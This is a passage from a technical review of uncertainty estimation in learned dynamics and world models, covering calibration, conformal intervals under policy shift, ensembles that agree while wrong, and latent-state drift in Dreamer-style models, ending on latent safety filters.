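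The correction greatly reduced the underdispersion but did not remove it. The uncorrected learned ensemble scored worse overall than climatology, a forecast made from the last 50 observations at the station, while the corrected ensemble was clearly better than climatology up to day 11. Climatology had almost perfect coverage, although it ignores the current state of the atmosphere. A report of coverage therefore also needs to include the width of the intervals, or a score such as the continuous ranked probability score, which depends on both coverage and width.

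### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee to rescaling, whatever the shape of the error distribution. It takes $n$ cases with known outcomes that the model didn't train on and computes a score for each, such as the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation. For coverage of $1 - \alpha$, it sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With this score, the interval for a new prediction extends that many predicted standard deviations to each side.

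The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ positions when the scores are ranked, so it lies at or below the chosen score with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

For rollouts, each case has to be a whole episode instead of a single time step. With nine episodes, a 90% interval has to use the largest of the nine scores, and with eight, no finite interval has the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over cases, so intervals can be too narrow in every fast turn, for example, if they are wide enough elsewhere.

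*HopCast* (2025), by Muhammad Bilal Shahid and Cody Fleming, learns from past errors in more detail and makes the rollout with a single network instead of an ensemble. A second component stores errors from earlier rollouts, each with the trajectory's starting state, the true state at that step and the step number. During a new rollout, it compares the starting state, predicted state and step number with these records and samples errors from similar cases. The average of the sampled errors corrects the forecast, and their range gives the interval. The interval can therefore shrink again when a rollout reaches a stage where past errors were small.

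The paper tests the method on five simulated systems, including the Lorenz system, at three levels of measurement noise. It calculates calibration error as the sum of the squared differences between the intended and actual coverage of nine intervals, from 10% to 90%.

| Method | Average calibration error | Equivalent gap per interval |
|---|---|---|
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 points |
| Ensemble, trajectory sampling | 0.075 | 9 points |
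| Ensemble, mean feedback | 0.21 | 15 points |
| Ensemble, moment matching | 0.68 | 27 points |

HopCast had the lowest average calibration error, but not the lowest on every system. On a model of nerve impulses, trajectory sampling was better calibrated at the two higher noise levels, with an error of 0.051 against HopCast's 0.32 in one case. Moment matching gave by far the narrowest intervals, whereas in the earlier linear example its spread equalled that of TS1. Intervals tended to widen as ensembles grew, but only up to a point. If an ensemble was still overconfident then, adding more members didn't fix it.

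The comparison may favour HopCast because the paper shuffles the individual time steps of all trajectories before splitting them into training and test data, so the stored errors and the test points can come from the same trajectory. Performance on new trajectories could be worse. The intervals are also calibrated only for one time step length and up to the longest horizon in the training data, and the user has to tune a setting that controls their width.

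Better calibration made little difference to planning in the paper's half-cheetah test. The planner of Chua and colleagues reached a reward of about 7,170 using HopCast as its dynamics model, and 7,100 using a probabilistic ensemble with trajectory sampling.

### When the policy changes

Every repair described so far assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to fit it. A new policy breaks this assumption even if the model and the physics stay the same, because it chooses different actions and reaches different states.

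Suppose 90% of the recorded actions are gentle pushes with prediction errors below 0.1, and the other 10% are hard pushes with errors spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. An interval of ±0.1 around the prediction covers 90% of the outcomes. If a new policy pushes hard half the time, the same interval covers only 50%.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on 192 one-step transitions of a physical robot arm, using a released world model that predicts image features. They drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, which the model predicted less accurately. Under the strongest shift, ordinary conformal intervals covered 55.0% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%.

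Their remedy gives more weight to the calibration cases that are more common under the new policy. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the weight is

$$w(s, a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $d$ is how often a policy visits the state and $\pi$ is how often it chooses the action there. In the pushing example, a gentle push gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a hard push gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The interval has to contain 90% of the total weight, so it widens to ±0.42 and covers 90% of outcomes under the new policy.

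If these frequencies are unknown, a classifier can estimate the weights by learning to distinguish the old policy's inputs from the new policy's. Training it doesn't require knowing what happened after the new policy's actions. If it is trained on equal numbers of inputs from each policy, an input that it assigns to the new policy with probability $h$ gets the weight $h/(1-h)$. In the robot test, coverage rose to 91.0% with exact weights and to 90.9% with estimated weights. The classifier's task was easy because Mittal and Gupta had created the shift from a single measure of movement size and gave the classifier that measure.

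Reweighting reduces the amount of useful data. In the pushing example, 500 calibration cases carry about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones. In the robot test, the strongest shift reduced 500 cases to the equivalent of 73. Capping the weights at five raised this to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights no longer described the new policy.

The method also requires the old data to include every kind of state and action that the new policy will use. Weighting cannot correct for cases missing from the data, and a policy that exploits the model may depend on those cases. The guarantee covers only single steps, and a guarantee for a whole trajectory would need further methods. Multiplying the weights of successive steps quickly becomes impractical, since a ratio of 1.5 at each of 50 steps gives a total weight of more than 600 million.

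A forecaster who keeps observing outcomes can refit the correction instead, as Kocsis and Baran did with their 60-day window. Even then, a sudden change can leave the old data out of date. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that supplies the learned ensemble's starting states. According to ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the first version of the learned ensemble performed worse when started from the new system's data, so ECMWF replaced it with a retrained version the same day. ECMWF could test for this in advance because it had trial data from the new system. A policy trained entirely inside a model provides no outcomes to refit with until someone runs it on the real system.

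## When ensemble members agree and are wrong

Rescaling an ensemble's spread doesn't help where all the members make nearly the same mistake. Let $\mu_i$ be the prediction of member $i$, $\bar\mu$ the average prediction and $y$ the true outcome. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their squared disagreement, which does not depend on the true outcome $y$. The remaining term is the error the members share. If five members predict 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99 and the truth is 1.50, the average squared error is 0.2502, and disagreement accounts for only 0.0002 of it.

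Members can come to share an error in several ways, and a check that exposes one of them can miss the others.

### Models that cannot represent the dynamics

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, studied models that are too small to represent the dynamics. No setting of such a network's weights reproduces the true system, and they call the resulting error model inadequacy. More data can't remove this error and can make the ensemble members agree more closely on the wrong answer.

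Suppose the next state is the square of the current state, the training states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each member can only fit a straight line. The best line predicts 1/3 everywhere, so at 0 every member is wrong by about 0.33. If each member trains on its own 100 transitions, their predictions at 0 have a standard deviation of about 0.03. With 10,000 transitions each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.003, but the error is still about 0.33.

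Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong prediction when the state leaves out a variable that matters. Suppose a push adds 0.4 metres per second to a cart's speed on a smooth floor and 0.2 on a rough one. If half the data come from each floor and the state doesn't include the floor type, every member learns to predict 0.3. On the smooth floor, each push then makes the predicted speed another 0.1 metres per second too low.

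Abbas and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 points from the curve $x + \sin 4x + \sin 13x$. Networks with three layers of 64 units fitted it well, and their disagreement was large only outside the data. Networks with a single layer of 64 or 2,048 units fitted parts of the curve badly, and their disagreement did not show which parts. A layer of 2,048 units can in principle represent such a curve closely, so the poor fit at that size was probably due to training rather than too few units.

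The variance that a network learns to predict did follow the errors within the training range, as the likelihood loss encourages.

The same difference affected planning on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself up. The planner combined estimates of future reward from rollouts of different lengths, and gave a rollout of length $h$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sigma_j^2\right)$$

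where $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty at step $j$ and $\tau$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. The dynamics model had only four hidden units. Without the weighting, its errors severely damaged learning. With learned variance as the uncertainty, the agent eventually performed as well as one that learned without a model, and needed less experience to get there. With ensemble variance, it did equally well at first, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the members had converged to similar, incorrect parameters.

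They also tracked how well each uncertainty estimate correlated with the squared error in an ensemble of 20 such networks. During training, the correlation fell for ensemble variance and rose for learned variance. Their sum had the highest correlation throughout. Four hidden units is an extreme restriction, and networks of ordinary size can represent Acrobot, so the experiment doesn't show how often inadequacy matters in practice.

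Model inadequacy causes errors even in familiar states, so ordinary held-out data can expose it. The errors will be larger than both the ensemble's spread and the known noise. If a larger network reduces the error but more data does not, the model probably lacks capacity. If neither helps, an input may be missing. The learned variance can show which states are affected, unless a faulty loss has driven that variance toward zero.

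### Members that share a network or their data

Ensemble members can also agree because they are mostly the same network. In the released model from the uncertainty-aware follow-up to the Robotic World Model, Singh found that each member shares 89% of its parameters with all the others. One recurrent network turns the robot's history into a list of numbers, and five small output networks each make a prediction from that list. If the recurrent network loses information about the robot's motion, none of the output networks can recover it.

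To measure how much this matters, Singh trained complete ensemble members independently. Over 100 steps, the error-to-spread ratio improved by a factor of 2.0 on one held-out pair of episodes, and by a factor of 1.8 when each episode was used for testing once. In the larger test, one-sigma coverage rose by only six percentage points and stayed far below 68%.

Separating the members may not explain all of the improvement. The independent ensemble had 3.5 times as many parameters, and its members saw the data in different orders. In the larger test, it also had three members instead of five. With parameter counts matched, the ratio still improved by a factor of 1.8, but that comparison was too small to confirm an effect of this size.

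Comparing the members' saved weights reveals shared parts within minutes. Training a few separate members then shows whether the spread on held-out data increases.

Ensemble members' training data can also be too similar, even if each member has its own bootstrap sample. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the energy of arrangements of carbon atoms. A simulation uses the forces derived from this energy to move the atoms step by step. The bootstrap ensemble's spread was often too small, especially for forces, probably because the data were closely related snapshots from continuous simulations. Resampling whole trajectories should make the members' training data differ more.

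### The same trend continued past the data

Members with no shared parts can still extrapolate in the same way. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that, along any line through the origin, such networks become almost exactly linear soon after the inputs leave the training range. Straight lines fitted to their predictions there always had an $R^2$ above 0.99. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the deviation from a straight line shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance.

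The theorem doesn't say that all members follow the same line. They will nearly do so if the data determine the slope well. Suppose a conveyor belt moves a box 0.1 metres per step toward a wall at 1.5 metres, where the box stops and the belt slides beneath it. The recordings cover only positions from 0 to 1 metre. Five members have learned

$$f_i(x) = x + 0.1 + c_i(x - 0.5)$$

with $c_i$ equal to −0.002, −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. On the recorded positions, no member is wrong by more than a millimetre. The table shows a rollout from 0.5 metres in which each member runs on its own predictions.

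| Step | True position (m) | Mean forecast (m) | Error (m) | Spread (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.006 |
| 11 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.027 |

The spread increases steadily and doesn't jump at the wall. By step 20, the error is 37 times the spread.

If the wall were not there, the recordings, the trained members and the spread would be the same, but the forecast of 2.50 metres would be correct. No score computed only from the recordings and the networks can therefore distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires a recorded transition at the wall, or someone who knows the wall is there.

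Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against applying the ReLU theorem to smooth units. A single unit of GELU, a common smooth alternative, becomes linear on one side and flattens to zero on the other, yet a GELU network diverged on both sides. Training a few members with a different type of unit is therefore one way to test for false agreement. If they disagree with the original ensemble outside the data, its agreement came at least partly from the architecture, but if they agree, all the members may still fail to predict the wall.

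Shared extrapolation also appears in experiments on physical systems. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, trained networks to infer gravitational acceleration from measurements of a pendulum, with training values between 5 and 15 metres per second squared. When the true value was higher, the predictions stayed near the top of the training range. The ensemble's spread rose but severely understated the error. For pendulum lengths far outside the training range, ensembles were still better calibrated than the two alternatives tested, a Bayesian neural network and dropout (which varies its predictions by switching off random units).

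Kurniawan and colleagues tested their carbon ensembles on perfect crystals compressed or stretched by up to 10%. For graphene and graphite, errors grew under large deformations, and the spread often grew too slowly. For diamond, most of the correct energies were more than one standard deviation from the prediction. The predicted energy levelled off as the crystal stretched, when it should have kept rising.

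Kurniawan and colleagues plotted the inputs along the two directions that captured 98% of the variation in the training data. The stretched and compressed diamond crystals hardly overlapped with the training data, even though it included 759 arrangements of diamond. A plot like this is an easy way to check for extrapolation. The researchers caution that extrapolation helps explain the large errors but does not fully explain the small spread.

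Other ensembles of this kind give mixed results. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023), 30 networks trained on liquid silicon predicted the energies of several crystal forms. For three of these forms, the spread of their predictions varied widely with the crystal's volume while the error stayed large and almost constant. An ensemble of eight networks for aluminium did better in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021), where its average error increased with the spread, although the spread was badly calibrated. Vakalis (2026) found in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but less reliably away from it.

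### Large models and models that smooth

Averaging reduces disagreement without reducing a shared error. If individual members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.74, the standard deviation is about 0.19 for averages of 16 members and about 0.09 for averages of 64. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* demonstrates this with ten groups of networks trained on four points from a sine curve. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 members, the disagreement between the group averages shrank, even far from the training points.

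The missing disagreement is within the groups. When disagreement is measured by mutual information, the total among all members equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them, so comparing individual members instead of group averages recovers the missing disagreement.

The paper's hypothesis is that a wide network averages over its many units in a similar way, so wide networks disagree less with one another. In ensembles of ten handwritten-digit classifiers, disagreement fell as width increased, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. But disagreement became slightly better at separating digits from clothing, so the smaller spread didn't make the ranking of images by disagreement worse. Ten smaller networks extracted from one wide network disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones, which fits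 the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

The paper also argues that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, whatever their starting weights. This holds only if each network's random starting function is negligible. In Kobayashi and colleagues' formula for very wide networks, part of the starting function remains away from the data, so the networks still disagree there. Width alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the disagreement disappears. The paper's evidence for single wide networks comes only from image classifiers, and a dynamics model may behave differently.

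Ensembles of graph networks can show little disagreement even when the networks are of ordinary size, possibly because passing information between neighbouring nodes makes the members' predictions similar. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested five-member ensembles on eight datasets and found that disagreement contributed little to the total uncertainty. On classification tasks, an ensemble assigned less than 1% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network did, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. When the test data differed from the training data, the gain stayed below 3%.

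The task on one dataset was to fill in traffic speeds on a road network. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) and the typical size of the prediction error.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian for every road | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
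| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant forecast, but its likelihood was much worse because it was so overconfident. Its members made nearly the same predictions despite having different weights, since on the other datasets, averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member.

Vieira and colleagues explain this with a bound. The energy of a set of predictions is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the two connected nodes. Let $\rho$ be the members' average energy and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ the lowest energy that still fits the training nodes exactly. If all members fit those nodes exactly, the disagreement variance, summed over all nodes, is at most

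$$\frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is small when some nodes have only weak connections to the training nodes. Take three nodes in a row, with known values of 0 and 2 at the ends and a prediction $m$ in the middle. The energy is $m^2 + (2-m)^2 = 2 + 2(m-1)^2$, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min} = 2$ and $\lambda = 2$. If the members' average energy is 2.02, the variance of $m$ is at most 0.01, and its standard deviation at most 0.1. The true value in the middle could still be 3, because smoothness limits how much the predictions vary and not how wrong they are.

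These experiments didn't involve rollouts. The graph world models that Song and Cai studied pass information between neighbours in a similar way, so their ensembles may have the same problem. A simple check is to compare the ensemble's likelihood on held-out data with those of a single member and a constant forecast. If the ensemble scores little better than one member, disagreement among its members adds little information about error.

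### Inputs that the networks ignore

If training makes a network insensitive to some feature of its input, the network can process an input far from the training data almost as if it were a training input. Suppose a walking robot trains only on flat ground, so its slope sensor always reads zero. In a linear model, the gradient for the sensor's weight is proportional to the reading, so training never changes that weight. If the ensemble members' starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, their predictions still differ by about 0.5 at a reading of 1, which is a useful warning.

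Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If each update removes 0.01% of a weight, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 updates. The members' disagreement at a reading of 1 then falls from 0.5 to about 0.003, and they all predict flat-ground motion on a slope.

Deeper networks can learn features that omit such differences. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Many of the dogs' features overlapped with the cats', because the task had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. A detector based on distance between features reached an AUC of only 0.537. In a latent world model, a rollout can also drift back toward states like those in the training data.

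A direct test is to change one input while holding the others fixed. If the change should physically affect the outcome but no member's prediction changes, their agreement is not evidence that they have modeled that input's effect correctly.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the strongest evidence against using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 kinds of image and tested them on nine unfamiliar image sets. The members' disagreement, measured by mutual information, detected unfamiliar images with an average AUC of 0.835. The entropy of a single network's prediction scored 0.860, and the average entropy of the five members scored 0.881. On one set of plant and animal photographs, disagreement scored 0.820 and a single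 network's entropy scored 0.896.

Disagreement did worse partly because the individual networks were uncertain. For example, if every member gives each of two classes a probability of one half, the average entropy is at its maximum of one bit, but the mutual information is zero because the members agree. Disagreement worked best on a set of images chosen because they make a trained network confident, on which members could make confident but conflicting predictions.

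This explanation doesn't apply directly to most dynamics models, because the means of their Gaussian predictions can differ by any amount, whatever the variances. A similar limit could affect world models that predict categories, or scores that divide disagreement by the predicted noise. The more general lesson still applies to dynamics models. Disagreement includes no explicit comparison with the training inputs, as Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study of networks that replace engineering simulations. Even so, the ensembles that Lu and colleagues tested on simulated robots detected unfamiliar inputs reasonably well.

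### When agreement on an unfamiliar input is correct

A defender of ensembles could reply that disagreement should estimate error, and that unfamiliar inputs don't always cause errors. Without the wall, the conveyor model is accurate well beyond its training data, so its low spread is correct. A novelty alarm would stop that rollout unnecessarily. Xu and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks learn a linear function everywhere if they have enough data and the data cover every direction from the origin. Li and colleagues treat a model's uncertainty and an input's novelty as separate questions.

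This is a good answer to the complaint that disagreement misses unfamiliar inputs. But it doesn't make agreement outside the data trustworthy, because the ensemble's spread is the same whether or not the wall is there. Low disagreement there shows only that networks of this type, trained in this way, tend to extrapolate from the data similarly. The real system may behave differently, depending on its physics.

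### What other methods would catch

A distance-based detector compares each input with the training inputs, for example by finding its nearest neighbour. It would flag the box at 1.5 metres whether or not there was a wall. It would miss the errors of a model that is too small, because those errors occur on inputs close to the training data.

Distance also depends on which quantities the detector compares and how it scales them. Raw physical quantities include the slope reading that a network may have discarded, but distances between raw images mean little. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative features raised a distance detector's AUC by an average of more than ten percentage points. The best features differed between unfamiliar datasets, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

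Randomised priors deliberately make an ensemble's members differ. Each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of a trained network and its own fixed random network. Training cancels the random part on the data, but much of it usually remains elsewhere. In the slope example, weight decay doesn't affect the fixed network, so the members would keep disagreeing about slopes. How much they disagree would depend on the scale of the random networks, not on how slopes affect the robot. In Abbas and colleagues' sine-curve experiment, ensembles with randomised priors missed the errors of small networks, just as ordinary ensembles did.

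A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty on how similar a new input is to the training inputs, as measured by a formula called a kernel. With a standard kernel on the raw inputs, the uncertainty rises far from the data. Tangsali and colleagues warn that with a kernel on learned features, an unfamiliar input can have features similar to those of the training data, in which case the uncertainty does not rise. Their Gaussian process also learns a separate variance for the errors that remain on the training data. Because the simulations had no randomness, this variance measured how poorly the model fit the data.

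The table compares these methods, along with the learned variance of an ordinary network.

| Case | Learned variance | Distance in raw inputs | Randomised priors | Gaussian process on raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input, model too small | Often a warning | No warning | No warning | Warning only through the misfit variance |
| Unfamiliar input, wrong forecast | Unreliable | Warning | Usually a warning | Warning |
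| Unfamiliar input, correct forecast | Unreliable | False alarm | Usually a false alarm | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar value of an ignored input | No warning | Warning | Warning | Warning, if the kernel uses that input |

Tangsali and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, dropout and an ensemble on a car-aerodynamics dataset, and all three generally gave higher uncertainty where errors were larger. Across that dataset and two others, on aerofoils and car crashes, how the methods compared depended on the data and the measure.

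Adding a distance score to ensemble disagreement can make the ranking of errors worse. Vakalis combined disagreement with distance from the training data, fixed the formula, and applied it to kinds of model that had not been used to choose it. The combined score ranked errors less well in both directions tested, while each model's own disagreement remained informative.

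## Latent world models whose uncertainty falls while the error grows

The detectors described so far work only when a rollout reaches inputs that look unfamiliar. In some latent world models, a rollout that goes wrong can instead return to familiar-looking states, so disagreement is low even as the physical error grows. The most direct evidence concerns the recurrent state-space model, the network inside Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from camera images.

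### The recurrent state-space model

A single image doesn't show how fast a robot is moving, so the model has to summarise past observations and actions in a latent state $z_t$. A recurrent network computes one part of $z_t$ from the previous latent state and action. The other part is sampled from Gaussians in some versions and from categorical distributions in others.

Two networks can supply the next latent state:

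$$\text{encoder: } q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad \text{transition model: } p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The encoder uses the new image $o_t$ to correct the latent state, while the transition model predicts the state without the image. In the real environment, a new image arrives at every step, so the encoder keeps correcting the state. During imagination there are no images, so the transition model runs on its own outputs. Two other networks turn a latent state into an image and a reward.

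Training maximises the sum, over recorded steps, of

$$\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

The first two terms favour latent states that reproduce the image and the reward $r_t$. The last term penalises any difference between the encoder's distribution and the transition model's. Every transition in this sum starts from a state the encoder has already corrected, which is teacher forcing in latent space. The loss therefore never measures error over a long imagined rollout.

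A latent state also has no fixed physical meaning. Wang and colleagues describe it as a learned statistic of the history, whose physical content may not be directly visible. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that matters for safety, such as the position of a hidden obstacle.

### What latent disagreement measures

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several small networks on the latent states of a single world model. Each network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) explain why they keep these predictors separate from the world model. An ensemble trained together with the encoder would have to predict latent states that keep changing, which can make training unstable. Ensembling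 a large world model would also require much more computation.

The training targets come from the encoder, so the predictors agree where a transition resembles the encoded training data. Their agreement doesn't show whether the real system would be in the state that the latent represents. The encoder may map an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state, or the transition model may move from an unfamiliar latent state to a familiar one. The predictors then receive an input similar to their training data, so their predictions should agree.

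The predictors also don't generate the rollout. They all receive the same imagined state, as under mean feedback, so their disagreement doesn't reflect any error the rollout has already accumulated.

The predictors in *Biased Dreams* have an even weaker link to the real system. According to the paper's appendix, they output only the recurrent part of the next latent state, which in a standard recurrent state-space model is fully determined by the previous latent state and action. They therefore learn to imitate one of the model's own networks, and the new image doesn't affect their target.

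### The *Biased Dreams* experiment

The researchers trained Dreamer on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. They used five random seeds per task and a million environment steps per run, and tested both Gaussian and categorical latent states. For each run, they also trained five latent predictors and measured how much the predictors disagreed, using the average pairwise divergence introduced earlier.

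They collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random states per run, then used the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. Some of the unfamiliar states came from rollouts with fixed action sequences, in which the actions no longer suited the predicted states.

From each start, they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps, with the policy choosing each action from the imagined state. That gives 500 rollouts across the five seeds for each kind of start. For comparison, they ran rollouts in which the encoder received an image at every step and the transition model predicted only one step ahead.

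To measure the physical error, the researchers used an extra decoder that recovers the robot's body positions from the latent state. They replayed the imagined actions in the simulator and averaged the absolute differences between the decoded and simulated positions. Adding the decoder hardly changed Dreamer's performance on the tasks. The decoder adds some error of its own, but predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate when the model kept receiving images, so decoder error can't explain most of the growth in the imagined rollouts.

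In those rollouts, physical error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low and stable from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but quickly fell to the same low level, while the physical error kept growing. Gaussian and categorical models behaved similarly.

Imagined rewards were also systematically higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. The reward predictions were accurate when the model received images at every step. The researchers suggest that imagined rollouts drift toward well-covered latent states, which for a trained agent are often states where it performs well.

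The reward comparison is harsher than normal use, however, because the simulated robot had to execute, without feedback, actions that the policy chose for the imagined robot. Once the two robots' states differed, those actions no longer suited the simulated one. The policy would probably earn more reward if it could observe the simulated robot. The overestimate therefore shows that the rollout mispredicted the reward for its own actions, but the experiment doesn't measure how much this error harmed the trained policy.

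### A map that pulls states back

*Biased Dreams* attributes the falling disagreement to an attractor, a region of latent space toward which the transition model moves nearby states. A one-dimensional example shows how an attractor can hide an error.

Suppose a policy balances a pole. It can correct leans from −1 to 1, which shrink by 20% per step, but larger leans grow by 20% per step. The training data contain only the correctable leans. For simplicity, let the latent state equal the lean.

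One model applies the learned map $z_{t+1} = 0.8\,z_t$ everywhere, so it moves every state toward the training region. A second model uses the same map inside that region but $z_{t+1} = 1.3\,z_t$ outside it. In both models, disagreement is 0.01 inside the training region and rises by 0.2 for each unit of distance beyond it. The real pole starts at a lean of 1.5.

| Step | True lean | Inward model: prediction | Error | Disagreement | Outward model: prediction | Error | Disagreement |
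|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 2.54 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 0.77 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3.73 | 0.49 | 3.24 | 0.01 | 5.57 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

Both ensembles assign the same disagreement to the same state. In the outward model, disagreement rises with the error only because the rollout moves away from the data. In the inward model, the low disagreement at step 3 is correct for a pole leaning at 0.77, whose motion the model can accurately predict, but the real pole is leaning at 2.59.

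Letting each predictor run its own rollout wouldn't solve this. If each one errs in the same direction at every step, their spread peaks at about 0.14 at step 2 and falls to 0.10 by step 5, because the inward map also shrinks the differences between them. Trajectory sampling helps when the learned dynamics preserve or stretch those differences, but not when an attractor erases them.

### How strong the evidence for an attractor is

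The researchers measured the growing physical error, the falling disagreement and the excess reward, but they only inferred the attractor from plots. For each task, they took the best-performing run, projected its latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the average movement in each part of the plane. An imagined rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of arrows. In a similar plot for a probabilistic ensemble that predicts the half-cheetah's physical state, a rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable.

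*Biased Dreams* describes these plots as qualitative observations, not definitive findings. The Gaussian model's latent state has 230 dimensions, so rollouts that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in the others. The comparison also changes several things at once. One model learns from images and the other from physical states, the tasks come from different simulation suites, and only the physical-state ensemble generates its own rollouts.

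The researchers selected the unfamiliar starting states for their very high disagreement, and the states that follow an extreme case tend to be less extreme even without an attractor. The fall in disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence for an attractor. Stronger evidence is that disagreement fell to the level of the most familiar states while physical error grew. The results from the familiar starts can also be explained without an attractor, since small errors can accumulate among well-covered states in any kind of model.

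The paper suggests that the cause is how variational latent models learn, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix the problem. It didn't test this hypothesis, for example by changing the training loss to see whether the attractor disappeared.

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found latent rollouts that left the training region instead of returning to it. They started 48 rollouts of 40 steps from real states of a simulated walker and used random actions. In an ordinary DreamerV3 model, the rollouts drifted until they were twice as far from their neighbours as any state in the agent's experience was from its own. The policy may explain the difference from *Biased Dreams*, because a trained policy chooses actions that would return a real robot to its usual gait, and random actions don't.

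Imagined states that leave the encoder's usual range don't always spoil a decision. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its dynamics model to reach latent states that give the right value for a goal, even if the encoder would never produce them. In plots of successful runs through a visual maze, the imagined states left the region of the encoded trajectory. The plots don't show how often such departures end in failure, because they include only successful runs. But they do show that using distance from the encoder's states as a warning sign can cause false alarms in models trained this way.

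Predicted latent features can also change in nearly the right direction when the physical prediction is wrong. Vakalis tested three self-supervised world models on a simulated cheetah by changing its actions and comparing the predicted and real effects after five steps. Across all latent features, the predicted and real changes had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the predicted change in the component that encodes torso speed was almost unrelated to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. For speed, these predictions were worse than assuming that changing the actions had no effect. Testing a latent rollout directly therefore requires recovering the physical quantities that matter and comparing them with the real outcome.

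### A safety filter that remembers a warning

Seo and colleagues built their latent ensemble for a safety filter, a program that replaces a robot's action when it might lead to failure. They use a simulated car to illustrate why the filter needs the ensemble. The world model had no data on the car entering a certain forbidden region. When an imagined rollout entered that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place in the next image. A filter that checked only the imagined state would have approved the action.

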